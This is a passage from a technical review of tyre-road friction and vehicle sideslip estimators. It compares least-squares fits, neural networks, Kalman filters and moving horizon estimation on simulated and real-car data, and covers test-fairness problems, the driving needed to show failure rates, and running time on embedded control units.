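Ribeiro and colleagues' friction network has no certified error bound, so the claim that it estimates friction better than least squares depends on simulated drives. A simulator supplies the true friction at every instant, which a road test seldom can. But the simulator also uses its own tyre model, and an estimator whose assumptions match that model has an advantage it may lose on a real car.

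### Least squares in Ahn's simulations

Ahn tested his brush-model estimator in CarSim on a 1,412 kg compact sedan with Magic Formula tyres. The estimator uses a 0.8 s window. *Estimation of Road Friction for Enhanced Active Safety Systems* (2009), an earlier version of the study by Ahn, Peng and Tseng, gives the window as 40 samples, so the solver has 80 equations for 41 unknowns (40 slip angles and one μ). In the standard test, the car travels at 60 km/h while the steering wheel swings 50 degrees to each side every four seconds.

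The solver turns a misfit into a correction by effectively inverting its Jacobian, the matrix describing how force and moment change with slip angle and μ. Ahn plots the matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. It is high at small slip, where μ has almost no effect, and at very large slip, where the slip angle has none. In both ranges, a small measurement error can cause a large error in the estimate.

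In simulations on a road with μ = 0.5, the estimates at 20 and 40 km/h had large errors or converged slowly, although the steering was the same as in the standard test. If the tyres followed the steering exactly, lateral acceleration would peak at about 0.5 m/s² at 20 km/h and 4.3 m/s² at 60 km/h. The road allows 4.9 m/s², so at 20 km/h the car would use only about a tenth of the available grip. With a steering-wheel ramp of up to about 100 degrees, the μ estimate converged quickly once the input was large enough, but the slip-angle estimate later began to diverge.

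The slow recovery from a poor starting guess (4 s from an error of 0.3) affects the slip angle estimate as well as the friction estimate. After an abrupt drop in friction, both were wrong for about a second, with the slip angle too small and μ too large. A small slip angle on a grippy road can produce the same lateral force as a large one on a slippery road, so the two errors partly mask each other.

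Using many samples helps avoid false minima. Ahn, Peng and Tseng also tried to solve for μ and the slip angle from a single sample. At μ = 0.2, the solver missed the global minimum and the estimate was completely wrong, while the fit to 40 samples gave better results. Each 40-sample fit took 15 ms on a 2 GHz PC, less than the 20 ms between samples.

Ahn also uses the brush model to derive a lower limit on μ that takes little computation. The self-aligning moment peaks at (27/256)μF_z·l, where l is half the length of the contact patch, so an observed moment τ implies that μ is at least 256τ/(27F_z·l). In the simulations this limit was always below the true μ, which is the safe direction for an error. But it can be far too low when the driving is gentle, and it depends on the brush model being accurate.

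Ahn's thesis also compares least squares with a nonlinear observer, but does not test a neural network. The observer estimated the slip angle more accurately and reacted faster to a new surface, but its friction estimate fluctuated at small slip. Ahn passed the observer's slip angle to the least-squares fit, which left the friction coefficient μ as the only unknown. This combination responded faster than the original fit and fluctuated less than the observer.

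### The 2019 comparison

Ribeiro and colleagues simulated a 1,100 kg rear-driven electric car, using a model with 32 states and Magic Formula tyres. They added noise matching the specification of a commercial inertial sensor. A chain of Kalman filters estimated the tyre forces, and a 5 Hz low-pass filter smoothed the signals before they entered the time-delay neural network (TDNN) described earlier.

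The least-squares fits used the same window of 50 samples with two different tyre formulas. One was the brush model and the other was Dugoff's model from 1969:

F = C tan α · (2 − λ)λ, where λ = μF_z / (2C tan α)

This holds for λ below 1. For larger λ the force is C tan α, so μ has no effect until C tan α exceeds half the friction limit. At a slip angle of 1 degree, the example tyre from earlier sections (C = 60,000 N/rad, F_z = 4,000 N) has C tan α = 1,047 N. A Dugoff fit at that angle could identify a μ below 0.52 but could not distinguish 0.6 from 1.0.

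The car drove in a constant turn at constant speed. In case 1, the friction coefficient μ took five values between 1.0 and 0.6, each for 10 s. In case 2, it fell from 0.9 to 0.8 under the front left wheel and from 0.8 to 0.7 under the front right. The table gives the root-mean-square errors in μ.

| | Case 1, left | Case 1, right | Case 2, left | Case 2, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.0346 | 0.0350 | 0.0638 | 0.0477 |
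| Least squares, Dugoff | 0.0421 | 0.0357 | 0.0652 | 0.0493 |
| Least squares, brush | 0.0546 | 0.0395 | 0.0666 | 0.0486 |

The network has the lowest error in every column, but the margin is often tiny. Its clearest advantage is on the left wheel in case 1, where its error is 18% below the Dugoff fit's and 37% below the brush fit's. On the right wheel, its error is only 2% below the Dugoff fit's. In both columns for case 1, switching from the brush to the Dugoff formula reduces the error more than switching from Dugoff to the network.

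In case 2, a program that always outputs 0.85 for the left wheel would have an error of 0.05, lower than that of all three estimators. Ribeiro and colleagues call the network's estimates in this case very accurate. They expected good results because the slip angles were larger than in case 1, but the errors on both wheels are higher.

The start of the run may explain this. Both methods output 0.5 until their first window is full, which takes half a second. If the reported error includes that half-second and the run lasts 20 s, the wait alone produces an error of 0.063 on the left wheel and 0.047 on the right, nearly all of the error in the table. Without that half-second, the network's error would be below 0.01, and the errors of the two fits would be between about 0.01 and 0.02. The network's result would then be better than the published one, but Ribeiro and colleagues don't state which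 part of the run they scored.

On a desktop computer with a 4 GHz processor, the network took an average of 0.594 ms per estimate and least squares took 3.379 ms, both well within the 10 ms between samples. The network's roughly 5,100 multiplications should take a few microseconds on such a processor, so most of the 0.594 ms is probably software overhead, and the ratio between the two methods' times could be quite different on an ECU.

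### Did the network win on its merits?

The network was trained and tested on data from the same simulator, which computes tyre forces with the Magic Formula. The two least-squares fits, however, used other tyre formulas. A least-squares fit with the wrong model settles on a wrong value however much data it gets, and Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the constant bias in the least-squares estimates to this mismatch. The effect can be large. A Dugoff fit to the force of the example brush tyre at tan α = 0.08, on a road with μ = 0.5, returns μ = 0.56.

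Ribeiro and colleagues could have made the comparison fairer by giving the least-squares estimator the Magic Formula, which they list among the models a fit could use, or by training the network on brush-model data and then testing it on the Magic Formula car. They report neither test. Their result therefore shows that an estimator with the right tyre behaviour built in does better than one without it, which is a weaker claim than that networks outperform least squares.

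Ribeiro and colleagues expect the network to "avoid model errors due to model discrepancy" because it learns from measured data, although in this study the data came from a simulator. When running, the network also relies partly on a tyre formula, because the Kalman filters that supply its force signal contain the Dugoff model with μ fixed at 0.8. Ribeiro and colleagues say that acceleration measurements correct most of the resulting error.

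The test roads were also easy for the network. All the friction values in case 2 are among the ten levels in its training set, and neither case goes below 0.6, so the comparison includes no snow or ice. The training statistics suggest that low friction was rare in the training data too. Ribeiro and colleagues report a correlation of 0.943 between estimated and true μ and a mean squared error of 0.00114. These figures are consistent only if the true values have a standard deviation of at most 0.10, whereas ten equally frequent levels from 0.3 to 1.2 would have a standard deviation of 0.29. If the average was around 0.8, at most about 4% of the samples could have had μ = 0.3.

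The similar error on the training and test sets also does not rule out overfitting, although they suggest it does. They assigned 70% of the data to training at random, and consecutive windows share 49 of their 50 samples. If they drew the windows individually, about 91% of the test windows had an immediate neighbour in the training set. Holding out whole drives would have been a stricter test.

No least-squares estimate diverges in any of the simulations, so they don't support the complaint that least squares lacks a stability guarantee, which the network also lacks. The least-squares failure they do show is bias. *Vehicle State and Tyre Force Estimation* similarly describes estimators with fixed tyre models as stable but open to bias from wrong tyre or road parameters.

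The network needed the same 1-degree slip threshold as least squares, so it did not detect friction from gentler driving either. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that the method still needs a benchmark or a field test.

A more recent result is also hard to attribute to the neural network alone. The review *Predictive Tires for Electric and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a friction estimator that combines a Kalman filter with a fuzzy neural network. Its error was about 20% lower than that of recursive least squares, which updates a fit with each new sample. But in simulation, the new Kalman filter reduced the error in longitudinal force by 26.6% and in self-aligning moment by 33.2% compared with a conventional one, so some of the 20% may come from these better inputs rather than from the network.

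### When the tyres change after training

In *Sensitivity-Orthogonal Residual Learning for Adaptive Sideslip and Cornering Stiffness Estimation* (October 2026), Ji, Won and Han trained a learned correction on a simulated car with some tyre stiffnesses and tested it with others. The 2019 study lacks this kind of test. They estimated sideslip angle instead of friction.

The basic estimator is a Kalman filter that uses yaw rate, lateral acceleration, speed and steering angle to estimate both the sideslip angle and the cornering stiffness of each axle. Estimating the stiffness lets the filter follow changes in the tyres. A learned corrector adds a term to the filter's predicted measurements to make up for effects that the simple vehicle model omits, such as load transfer. The corrector consists of fixed nonlinear functions with trained output weights, like the last layer of a neural network.

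The corrector and the stiffness estimate compete. The filter adjusts the stiffness only in response to the gap between predicted and measured signals. If the corrector has learned to explain that gap, little is left to tell the filter that the tyres have changed. Ji and colleagues prevent this with a constraint. Let d be the sequence of gaps over a drive, g the corrector's output, and Ψ the matrix of changes in the predicted measurements that a small change in each stiffness would cause. A least-squares estimate of the stiffness change is

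(ΨᵀΨ)⁻¹Ψᵀd

Subtracting g from d leaves this estimate unchanged if Ψᵀg = 0. The constraint holds exactly on each of the eleven training drives and removes two of the corrector's free parameters per drive, which leaves only 8 of the smallest corrector's 30 parameters free. The guarantee applies to the fit over a whole training drive, not to the running filter, so Ji and colleagues measured the filter's response in simulation.

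The correctors were trained at 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1 times the nominal tyre stiffness. In the table, a response of 1 means that the estimated stiffness changes by as much as the real stiffness, averaged over the two axles.

| Corrector | Parameters | Sideslip error | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.245° | 0.77 |
| Unconstrained | 30 | 0.273° | 0.79 |
| Unconstrained | 830 | 0.236° | 0.39 |
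| Constrained | 30 | 0.214° | 0.88 |
| Constrained | 830 | 0.191° | 1.01 |

The large unconstrained corrector would pass an ordinary accuracy test, because its sideslip error is slightly lower than the plain filter's, but it halved the filter's ability to detect a change of tyres. Most of the drives behind these figures were also used for training, but the pattern was the same at 0.9 times the nominal stiffness, which was not in the training data.

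Changing the tyres on only one axle caused more trouble. When the front stiffness changed by 15%, the filter with the small unconstrained corrector moved its front stiffness estimate by only 14% of that change, and moved its rear estimate by 53% of it in the opposite direction. Over all the one-axle tests, the mean sideslip error was 0.329° with this learned corrector, 0.293° with the physical model alone and 0.263° with the constrained corrector.

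Ji and colleagues also reduced the stiffness of all four tyres by 20% partway through a drive. All three versions adapted within about 20 s, but the unconstrained corrector took 4 to 5 s longer than the others to capture 90% of the change.

These results do not show that every learned estimator ignores new tyres. *Application of Neural Networks to External Parameter Estimation for Nonlinear Vehicle Models* describes a network that supplies tyre stiffness and maximum friction to a physical model, and reports that it generalises over tyre type, tread depth and surface. Only the network adapts in that design, so no separate stiffness estimate can conflict with its output.

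### Load, temperature and noise

Physical models can give wrong estimates that appear precise when conditions leave the range they describe. *Verifying Physics-Informed Neural Network Fidelity using Classical Fisher Information* (2026) describes a car driving over bumps that make the tyre load fluctuate quickly, an effect for which the simplified tyre model has no term. The estimated tyre parameters shifted to compensate, but their standard deviations stayed very small, so a controller that relied on them would have accepted the wrong values. Leaving out the car's roll had a similar effect, because the tyre parameters then had to compensate for the missing load transfer.

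*AI-Based Vehicle State Estimation Using Multi-Sensor Perception and Real-World Data* compares a learned estimator with an unscented Kalman filter and a Luenberger observer. On one test section with almost no friction, an artificial stability controller held the wheel speeds constant. Both model-based estimators then gave sideslip angles of the wrong size and even the wrong sign, and their speed estimates stayed at the last known value. They depend on wheel speeds and steering angles, which provide almost no information about a car's motion when the tyres have no grip. Additional sensors could help with any estimation method, so the test does not isolate the effect of learning.

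Battery research has more examples of deliberate tests beyond the training range. Battery management software estimates a cell's state of charge (the energy left in it) and state of health (how much it has aged). *StateFormer* (2026) trained a network on batteries at 25 to 35 °C and tested its health estimates at 40 and 45 °C, with noise of 1% to 5% on current and voltage. The estimates stayed close to the true values. However, these temperatures are only modestly outside the training range, and batteries age slowly, whereas μ can fall by 0.7 within one sample. *A virtual sensor fusion approach for state of charge estimation* (2025) summarises an earlier test on simulated cells, in which a learned estimator followed the state of charge faster and more accurately than an extended Kalman filter, but its output was less smooth.

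A bigger gap is that Ribeiro et al. and Ojala do not simulate a sensor that sticks, drifts or fails. Both add random noise to their simulated signals, but noise largely averages out over a window of 50 samples, whereas a constant offset does not.

### The first shared friction benchmark

The studies by Ahn and by Ribeiro and colleagues used different cars, tyres and manoeuvres, so their error figures cannot be compared. Ojala cites work on friction estimation from as early as 1997, but describes his October 2026 dataset as the first open-source benchmark for the task. He plans to release the data and code once the paper is accepted.

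The benchmark is one simulated drive in a 1,669 kg sedan on flat ground, through patches of different friction. Ojala used it to test FrictionMap, which reconstructs the friction along a route after the drive. FrictionMap computes μ from the forces at moments when a tyre slipped heavily, ignoring the rest of the drive, and fits a smooth curve through the results. Its mean absolute error was 0.050, against 0.103 for the best of eight Kalman-filter variants. FrictionMap has one advantage in this comparison, because it can correct earlier estimates with data from later in the drive, which a car that has to brake immediately doesn't have.

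Ojala also checked the estimators' own error bars. The true μ should lie within one standard deviation of the estimate about 68% of the time. The figure was 75% for FrictionMap, but only 8% and 9% for two of the simpler Kalman filters, whose estimates were badly wrong and whose error bars were far too narrow. The versions that ignored uninformative data reached 88% to 90%, so their error bars were somewhat too wide.

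The benchmark does not yet show which family performs better, because Ojala tested neither a neural network nor a least-squares fit over a window. The 2019 network would need new training data before it could be tested on the benchmark. Its original data covered slip angles up to 0.12 rad in steady turns, while FrictionMap takes its friction values from moments when the combined slip exceeds 0.15, often under braking or acceleration. If the new data came from the same simulator and tyre model as the benchmark, the network would again have the advantage it had in 2019. Ojala expects FrictionMap to do worse in natural driving, where tyres reach their grip limit less often.

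Battery-charge estimators have had a stricter test for several years. In *A Blind Modeling Tool for Standardized Evaluation of Battery State of Charge*, Kollmeyer, Naguib and colleagues point out that most papers use their own dataset, and that researchers who compare several algorithms may put more skill or effort into one of them. McMaster University's *Tesla 2170 Cell Data and SOC Estimation Blind Modeling Tool* (2024) provides shared training data and tests the finished estimator on data its designer has not seen. A blind test would have exposed an unfair choice of tyre model in the 2019 comparison, provided the hidden data came from a different tyre.

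Researchers studying sideslip can use some public recordings from real cars, as Ji and colleagues did for part of their study, but much of the industry's data remains closed. *Cross-Vehicle Transferability of Lateral Velocity Estimation on Production Vehicles through Input Selection* (2026) studies whether an estimator developed on some production cars works on others, but a confidentiality agreement with the industrial partner prevents the release of its data.

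## Measurements on real vehicles

To measure an estimator's error on the road, engineers need a more accurate instrument that measures the same quantity. For the sideslip angle, a test car can carry an optical sensor aimed at the road surface, or a satellite receiver combined with precise inertial sensors. Both are too expensive for production cars. Friction has no equivalent instrument, because engineers can determine μ from a car's behaviour only when its tyres are close to sliding. The best road data are therefore for the sideslip angle, or for the sideways speed, which gives the angle once the forward speed is known.

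### Sideslip in a single car

For *A Robust Hybrid Observer for Side-slip Angle Estimation* (2023), Bou Ghosn, Nolte and colleagues recorded 5.7 hours of driving in an Audi A6. They drove through Braunschweig in normal weather and performed harsh manoeuvres on a test track in varying weather. A satellite and inertial system with two antennas supplied the reference. They used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing.

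The study compared an extended Kalman filter, a recurrent network and the feed-forward network it proposes, which uses only the current sample. Both networks receive sensor signals and a value calculated from a simple vehicle model. The table gives mean absolute errors in the sideslip angle.

| | Kalman filter | Recurrent network | Feed-forward network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test set | 0.24° | 0.19° | 0.14° |
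| City manoeuvre, up to 0.35 g sideways | 0.23° | 0.13° | 0.10° |
| Track manoeuvre, up to 0.85 g sideways | 0.56° | 0.43° | 0.25° |

The feed-forward network roughly halves the filter's average error in every row, but the largest errors are far above these averages. On the track, the filter's error reached 4.6°, eight times its average for that manoeuvre, and at times the recurrent network was no better.

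Two details of the set-up may have helped the networks. Bou Ghosn and colleagues made sure the training and test sets both contained gentle and harsh driving, but they do not state whether they kept each drive within one set. A random split would have put near-copies of the test data into the training set, as may have happened with Ribeiro and colleagues' friction network. Bou Ghosn and colleagues also describe how they trained the networks but not how they tuned the filter.

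More recent work replaces recurrent networks with transformers, which weigh all the samples in a long window against one another. Kalyanasundaram, Chandra Sekaran and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Machine Learning in Virtual Sensors for Vehicle Sideslip Angle Estimation*, trained a transformer on the onboard signals of a real car. They note that learned estimators make errors more often in situations that are rare in the training data, which they call the "long-tail" problem. Their transformer therefore also outputs an uncertainty, and they combine the transformer with two simple vehicle models.

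Model-based estimators have improved too. In *An adaptive approach to real-time estimation of vehicle sideslip*, Liao and Borrelli (2019) use one Kalman filter to correct the tyre stiffness used by another. They prove a stability property and test the method on a vehicle.

The strongest claim for networks comes from a comparison on a simulated car. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Sideslip angle estimation of ground vehicles*, tested five estimators and concluded that the network "can perform well in all manoeuvres once the training datasets are properly selected". The estimators ran on a real vehicle controller, but CarSim simulated the car and generated the network's training data. One of the four test manoeuvres, a slalom, used the same steering input as the training data, a sine wave of 90° at 0.25 Hz. At μ = 0.4, the friction also matched the training data.

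The lane changes were harder for the network. At 70 km/h on a road with μ = 0.4, its average relative error was 10%, compared with 176% for the better of two Kalman filters. But those filters assumed that tyre force rises linearly with slip angle, which is wrong near the grip limit. Liu and colleagues rate the network's ability to generalise as "low" and that of the other four estimators as "high", because the network is specific to one vehicle and to the manoeuvres in its training data.

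### The same estimator in another vehicle

*Cross-Vehicle Transferability of Lateral Velocity Estimation on Production Vehicles through Input Selection* surveys 18 studies of learned sideslip and sideways-speed estimators, only one of which tried to make an estimator work in a second vehicle. Schäfke and colleagues, who wrote the paper, then ran such a test on production vehicles and published it in November 2026.

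A small recurrent network was trained on recordings from a compact car weighing 1,720 kg. The recordings totalled 22 minutes and covered 27 manoeuvres, each used entirely for training or entirely for testing. The network's inputs were yaw rate, two accelerations, steering angle and average wheel speed. It was then run in an SUV (2,150 kg) and a van (2,650 kg) without retraining. For comparison, an extended Kalman filter was tuned on the compact car and applied to the other two vehicles unchanged, without correcting the mass.

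The table gives errors in sideways speed on test manoeuvres not used in the design. The network's figures are averages over nine training runs. At 50 km/h, an error of 0.24 m/s corresponds to a sideslip error of about 1°.

| Vehicle | Test data | Network, RMS error | Network, largest error | Filter, RMS error | Filter, largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact car | about 2 min | 0.016 m/s | 0.08 m/s | 0.035 m/s | 0.09 m/s |
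| SUV | 2.1 min | 0.173 m/s | 0.79 m/s | 0.125 m/s | 0.81 m/s |
| Van | 1.6 min | 0.572 m/s | 1.25 m/s | 0.216 m/s | 0.61 m/s |

The network's smaller error on the compact car means little, because the reference instrument is accurate only to about 0.1°, or 0.024 m/s at 50 km/h. The network's error is 36 times as high in the van as in the compact car, and the filter's is 6 times as high.

The van drove in steady circles at sideways speeds of about 2 m/s, which is outside the range of the training data. The network's estimate levelled off at about 1 m/s. Its output, like the friction network's, is bounded for all inputs, and this stability property may have contributed to the error. The filter followed the larger speeds even though it assumed the wrong vehicle mass. In its model, sideways acceleration depends on the ratio of tyre stiffness to mass, and heavier vehicles tend to have stiffer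 tyres, so the errors in stiffness and mass may have partly cancelled.

In the SUV, the ranking of the network and the filter depended on the manoeuvre. On a separate set of manoeuvres, the network had the lower RMS error (0.208 m/s against the filter's 0.250 m/s), and the filter's largest error was 1.63 m/s, almost twice the network's.

Tests on the original compact car alone would not have shown which designs transfer badly to other vehicles. When Schäfke and colleagues added the drive and brake torques to a set of eight inputs, the error in that car fell only from 0.028 to 0.026 m/s, but the error in the two unseen vehicles rose from 0.368 to 0.458 m/s. Their explanation is that the network has learned how the compact car responds to torque, and the same torque accelerates a heavier vehicle less.

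Some of the loss in accuracy comes from the recordings, not the vehicles. In the compact car's data, 56% of the cornering was to the right. Adding mirror-image copies of the training data reduced the network's error by 11% in the SUV and 8% in the van. Adding random constant offsets to the measured accelerations, like those caused by a sloping road or an uneven load, reduced the error by 7% in the van. The results in the table include both changes. Different drivers also drove the three vehicles on different tracks and days, so the effects of the vehicle and the recording cannot be separated.

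There is little evidence on other changes. Liu and colleagues report that a recurrent network by Gräber and colleagues generalised well over different tyres and road surfaces. But neither the Audi test nor the three-vehicle test repeats a drive with only the tyres or only the load changed, or in a different season.

### Moving horizon estimation on the racetrack

Ngoune and colleagues ran their MHE, which uses the sine tyre model, on recorded laps by three cars. Two are historic racing cars, a 1965 Ferrari 250 LM and a 1963 Corvette Grand Sport, recorded in a public database with satellite and inertial reference data. The third is an autonomous Super Formula car with an optical speed sensor, recorded in Abu Dhabi. For the historic cars, the vehicle model contained only the dimensions, mass and a rough estimate of the yaw inertia, but the estimated sideways speed still followed the reference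 closely, including in hard cornering.

In Abu Dhabi, the researchers deliberately started MHE with a grip coefficient far below the correct value. Its estimate of sideways speed was wrong on entry to the first corner but recovered by mid-corner, within a fraction of a second. An unscented Kalman filter that started with too low a grip limit stayed biased. The same filter was very accurate when its tyre parameters were fitted to that lap, and MHE came close to that accuracy after one corner. However, the biased filter could not adjust its tyre parameters, so much of MHE's advantage could come from estimating grip rather than from optimising over a window.

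They also varied the window length from 0.05 to 1 s, and the error rose at both ends of the range. Short windows let through more noise, while long windows cover a wider range of slip angles, over which the sine model fits less well. The convergence theorems for MHE favour long windows, but they assume a correct model.

No instrument in the trial measured the track's friction, so there was a reference for the sideways speed but not for the grip coefficient. The trial also didn't include a neural network. The road tests described here compare either networks or MHE with Kalman filters, but none compares a network with MHE or with a plain NLS fit on the same drives.

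The data for such a comparison probably exist already. Da Lio and colleagues' study, the only earlier one that aimed at transfer between vehicles, used public recordings of two racing cars from the 1960s, apparently the same pair. According to Schäfke and colleagues, a network with built-in kinematic equations lost only a little accuracy on the second car, while an unstructured network failed badly. Since Ngoune and colleagues have published their code, others could run it on the same laps as those networks.

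### Friction in gentle driving

Researchers have tried using neural networks to estimate tire-road friction in real cars since at least the 1990s. *Application of Neural Networks in the Estimation of Tire/Road Friction* (1997) describes a system built into the front suspension of a passenger car. The system used side force and self-aligning torque, the two signals Ahn later used for least squares. In *A Study of Low-Friction Road Estimation using an Artificial Neural-Network* (2018), Seo, Kim and colleagues report that their network did better in a real car than algorithms based on vehicle dynamics, but the abstract gives no figures.

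*Maximum Tire-Road Friction Coefficient Estimation* reports a less favourable result. Lex and colleagues found a recurrent network accurate enough for adjusting the timing of automatic emergency braking, but they could not always replicate the results. The network sometimes gave different friction estimates in similar driving states.

In *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals*, Hariharan, Basiri and Singh (June 2026) attempt the hardest case, a car cruising with almost no slip. They classify the road as "grip" (dry or damp) or "slip" (snow or ice) rather than estimating μ, and they leave out wet roads. Their data come from one electric car on winter tyres, with about 20 hours on dry or damp roads and 10 hours on snow or ice. An optical sensor supplied the labels.

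One classifier combines many decision trees and uses four quantities calculated from each 4 s window of data, such as the average size of the slip ratio. The other is a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns in 2 s windows of raw signals. The decision trees recognised 92% of the slippery windows and 98% of the others. The network recognised 89% and 99%, respectively.

These figures are probably too high, because Hariharan and colleagues assigned individual windows to training and testing at random, and consecutive windows share at least 95% of their data. They acknowledge the problem and show results for new drives, but only as plots. On those drives, the network sometimes classified dry roads as snow when the car accelerated or braked.

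Even if the figures were right, the classifiers could raise many false alarms in ordinary use. Judging by the published precision figures, the test set contained about as many slippery windows as grippy ones. If snow and ice instead made up 1% of a car's driving, then out of 10,000 windows the decision trees would detect 92 of the 100 slippery ones but also classify 198 of the others as snow, so about two out of three warnings would be false. Smoothing the output over 30 results would remove some of these false warnings but add a delay of about 3 s, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 83 m.

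### Friction at the grip limit

Friction is much easier to estimate when the tyres are about to slide, because the car's total horizontal acceleration divided by gravitational acceleration then roughly equals μ. *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (Oeltjen, Sobolewski and colleagues, 2025) uses this relationship directly, without a neural network or a tyre model. The software detects a slide when the measured motion differs too much from the commanded motion, and estimates friction from the highest acceleration outside slides.

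The test vehicle was a 1:10-scale model car that drove indoors on tile, cardboard and acrylic. In 56 runs, the detector found all 148 slides and raised two false alarms. Its detection times differed from the visible start of the slide by 0.4 to 0.6 s on average. The reference friction was measured by pulling the car with a force gauge until it slid.

| Surface | Measured μ | Average estimate | Mean absolute error |
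|---|---|---|---|
| Tile | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| Cardboard | 1.02 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| Acrylic | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.14 |

On every surface, the average estimate is within about 0.02 of the measured value. Individual estimates are much less accurate than the average, in which positive and negative errors cancel. All three averages are slightly too high, and overestimates are more dangerous than underestimates. This bias is expected from a method that picks the highest reading, since sensor noise can raise a maximum but seldom lowers it. A maximum also cannot fall when the car reaches a more slippery surface unless the software resets it.

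Oeltjen and colleagues list the errors that five earlier papers reported for friction estimators. The two learned methods have mean errors of 0.019 and 0.043, and two Kalman filters have errors of 0.127 and 0.142, but another model-based method has errors of 0.01 to 0.02. These figures cannot be used to rank the methods because they come from different vehicles, surfaces and manoeuvres.

### How much driving a failure rate requires

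Most of these tests report an average error, which can hide brief failures. If the best estimator in the Audi were wrong by 5° for four seconds in every hour, its average error of 0.14° would rise by only about 0.005°, even if those were the only seconds when stability control had to act.

Engineers can instead define a failure, such as an error above 5°, and count how often it happens. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when n is about 3/p. Testers therefore need about 300 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure probability is below 1%, and 459 to be 99% confident.

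The same rule applies to hours of driving. Showing that failures occur less than once per 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours without a failure, and showing that they occur less than once per million hours takes about 3 million. A fleet of 100 test cars, each driving eight hours a day, would need four days for the first target and ten years for the second. One failure raises the requirement from 3/p to about 4.7/p, and a second raises it to 6.3/p. Retraining the network produces a new estimator, so the count restarts from zero.

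The published tests are much too short to support such claims. The Audi's test set lasts about 1.1 hours. Even if an estimator never failed in that time, the data would only show that it fails less than about 2.6 times per hour. The test manoeuvres of the SUV and the van last 3.7 minutes in total, which would give a limit of about 49 failures per hour.

The Audi's test set contains about 200,000 samples, but neighbouring samples are not independent trials. If the set included 50 separate hard bends, for example, and the estimator failed on none of them, the failure probability per bend could still be as high as 6%.

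Long drives in ordinary conditions have a similar weakness. If a car meets an icy bend once per 100 hours, 3,000 hours of driving include about 30. Even if the estimator fails in none of these, its true failure rate in icy bends could still be as high as 10%.

Testing a rare situation deliberately requires far less driving than waiting for it to occur on the road. If an estimator handles 300 icy bends on a test track without a failure, its failure probability per bend is below 1% with 95% confidence. If drivers meet one icy bend per 100 hours, this corresponds to less than one such failure per 10,000 hours. Showing the same through ordinary driving would take 30,000 hours without such a failure. The calculation assumes that the bends on the track resemble those on the road and that the rate at which drivers meet them is known. It also leaves out failures in conditions that nobody thought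 to reproduce.

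## Running time and memory on embedded processors

An estimator that works well on a test track still has to run on the car's electronic control unit (ECU), whose processor is much slower than a desktop computer's and also runs other software. Ribeiro and colleagues chose a neural network partly because they expected it to run reliably in real time.

### Why the slowest case counts

Control software works in fixed cycles, and an estimate that arrives late cannot be used in its own cycle. Suppose a solver has 10 ms per estimate and takes 2 ms on average, but 12 ms for one window in 10,000. At 100 windows per second, it misses a deadline about every 100 seconds, even though its average time is well within the limit. The misses also tend to come at bad moments, because an iterative solver is slowest when its starting guess is poor, for instance just after the car has driven onto ice.

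Engineers judge control software by its worst-case execution time (WCET). *Time-Certified and Efficient NMPC via Koopman Operator* (2026) gives two requirements for predictive control in production, a low average execution time and a WCET below the sampling period, and notes that most research has addressed the first. It estimates the WCET by dividing the worst-case number of operations by the average number the processor performs per second. Because it uses an average speed, the result is an approximation and not a strict bound.

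Measurements alone cannot establish a strict bound on worst-case execution time, because a later run may be slower. Such a bound requires an analysis of the compiled code and the processor, which published studies seldom include. *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (2026), for example, reports timings for defined scenarios but leaves a strict bound to future work.

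A feed-forward network performs the same operations for every input, but its running time is constant only if the software and the processor are also predictable. In tests for real-time audio, *ANIRA* (2025) found that the common neural-network libraries LibTorch, TensorFlow Lite and ONNX Runtime all allocated memory while they ran, and that LibTorch also made threads wait for one another. The time these steps take depends on what else the computer is doing. Graphics processors and modern accelerators also have unpredictable timing, according to *MultiVic* (2025), because of the way they execute programs and because their cores compete for shared memory.

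A small network on a simple chip avoids most variation in running time. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) converted small tanh networks into plain C and ran them on a 128 MHz Cortex-M33 microcontroller. The networks control a quadrotor and a cart that balances a pole. Over 1,000 runs of each network, the standard deviation of the running time stayed below 24 ns, about three clock cycles. The running time was therefore nearly constant, although a standard deviation does not give the maximum. The tanh function is one remaining source of variation, because library versions often take different branches for small and large inputs. Computing tanh with a lookup table or a fixed polynomial removes this variation.

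### Counting the operations

The friction network has 100 inputs, 50 hidden units and one output. Its 5,101 parameters are 5,000 weights into the hidden layer, 50 weights out of it and 51 biases. Each estimate takes 5,050 multiply-add operations and 50 evaluations of tanh.

A least-squares fit of the brush model takes less work per step than one might expect. With u = 1/μ as the unknown, the force formula for a tyre that is not yet sliding completely becomes

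F = a − bu + cu², where a = C tan α, b = a²/(3F_z) and c = a³/(27F_z²)

The coefficients a, b and c do not depend on μ, so the software can compute them once, when a sample arrives. Each Gauss–Newton step then takes about four multiply-adds per sample for the residual and derivative, and two more for the sums. For a window of 50 samples, that is about 300 multiply-adds per step, plus a division. If the solver also fits the stiffness C, the count rises to about 500. One pass through the network takes as many multiply-adds as 17 steps with one unknown or 10 with two, not counting the tanh evaluations.

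The number of steps the solver needs depends on its starting guess. The table shows a hard case for the example tyre (C = 60,000 N/rad, F_z = 4,000 N) at tan α = 0.08. All data in the window come from ice with μ = 0.3 and contain no noise, and the solver starts from the dry-road value of μ = 1.0.

| Steps allowed | Multiply-adds | Estimate of μ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.421 |
| 2 | 600 | 0.327 |
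| 3 | 900 | 0.302 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 0.300 |

Capping the number of steps limits the maximum running time, but a cap that is too low causes friction to be overestimated. Four steps are enough here, and they take about a quarter as long to run as the network.

Ahn's fit requires more computation because it has 40 unknown slip angles. A general-purpose solver needs about 80,000 multiply-adds per step. However, each slip angle appears in only two of the 80 equations, and a solver written to exploit this would need roughly 2,000.

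These counts suggest that software overhead, such as setting up a general-purpose solver, inflated the 2019 desktop times for both least squares and the network. At one operation per cycle, the 3.379 ms that Ribeiro and colleagues report would be enough for about 45,000 of the 300-operation steps.

### Checking the figures for neural moving horizon estimation

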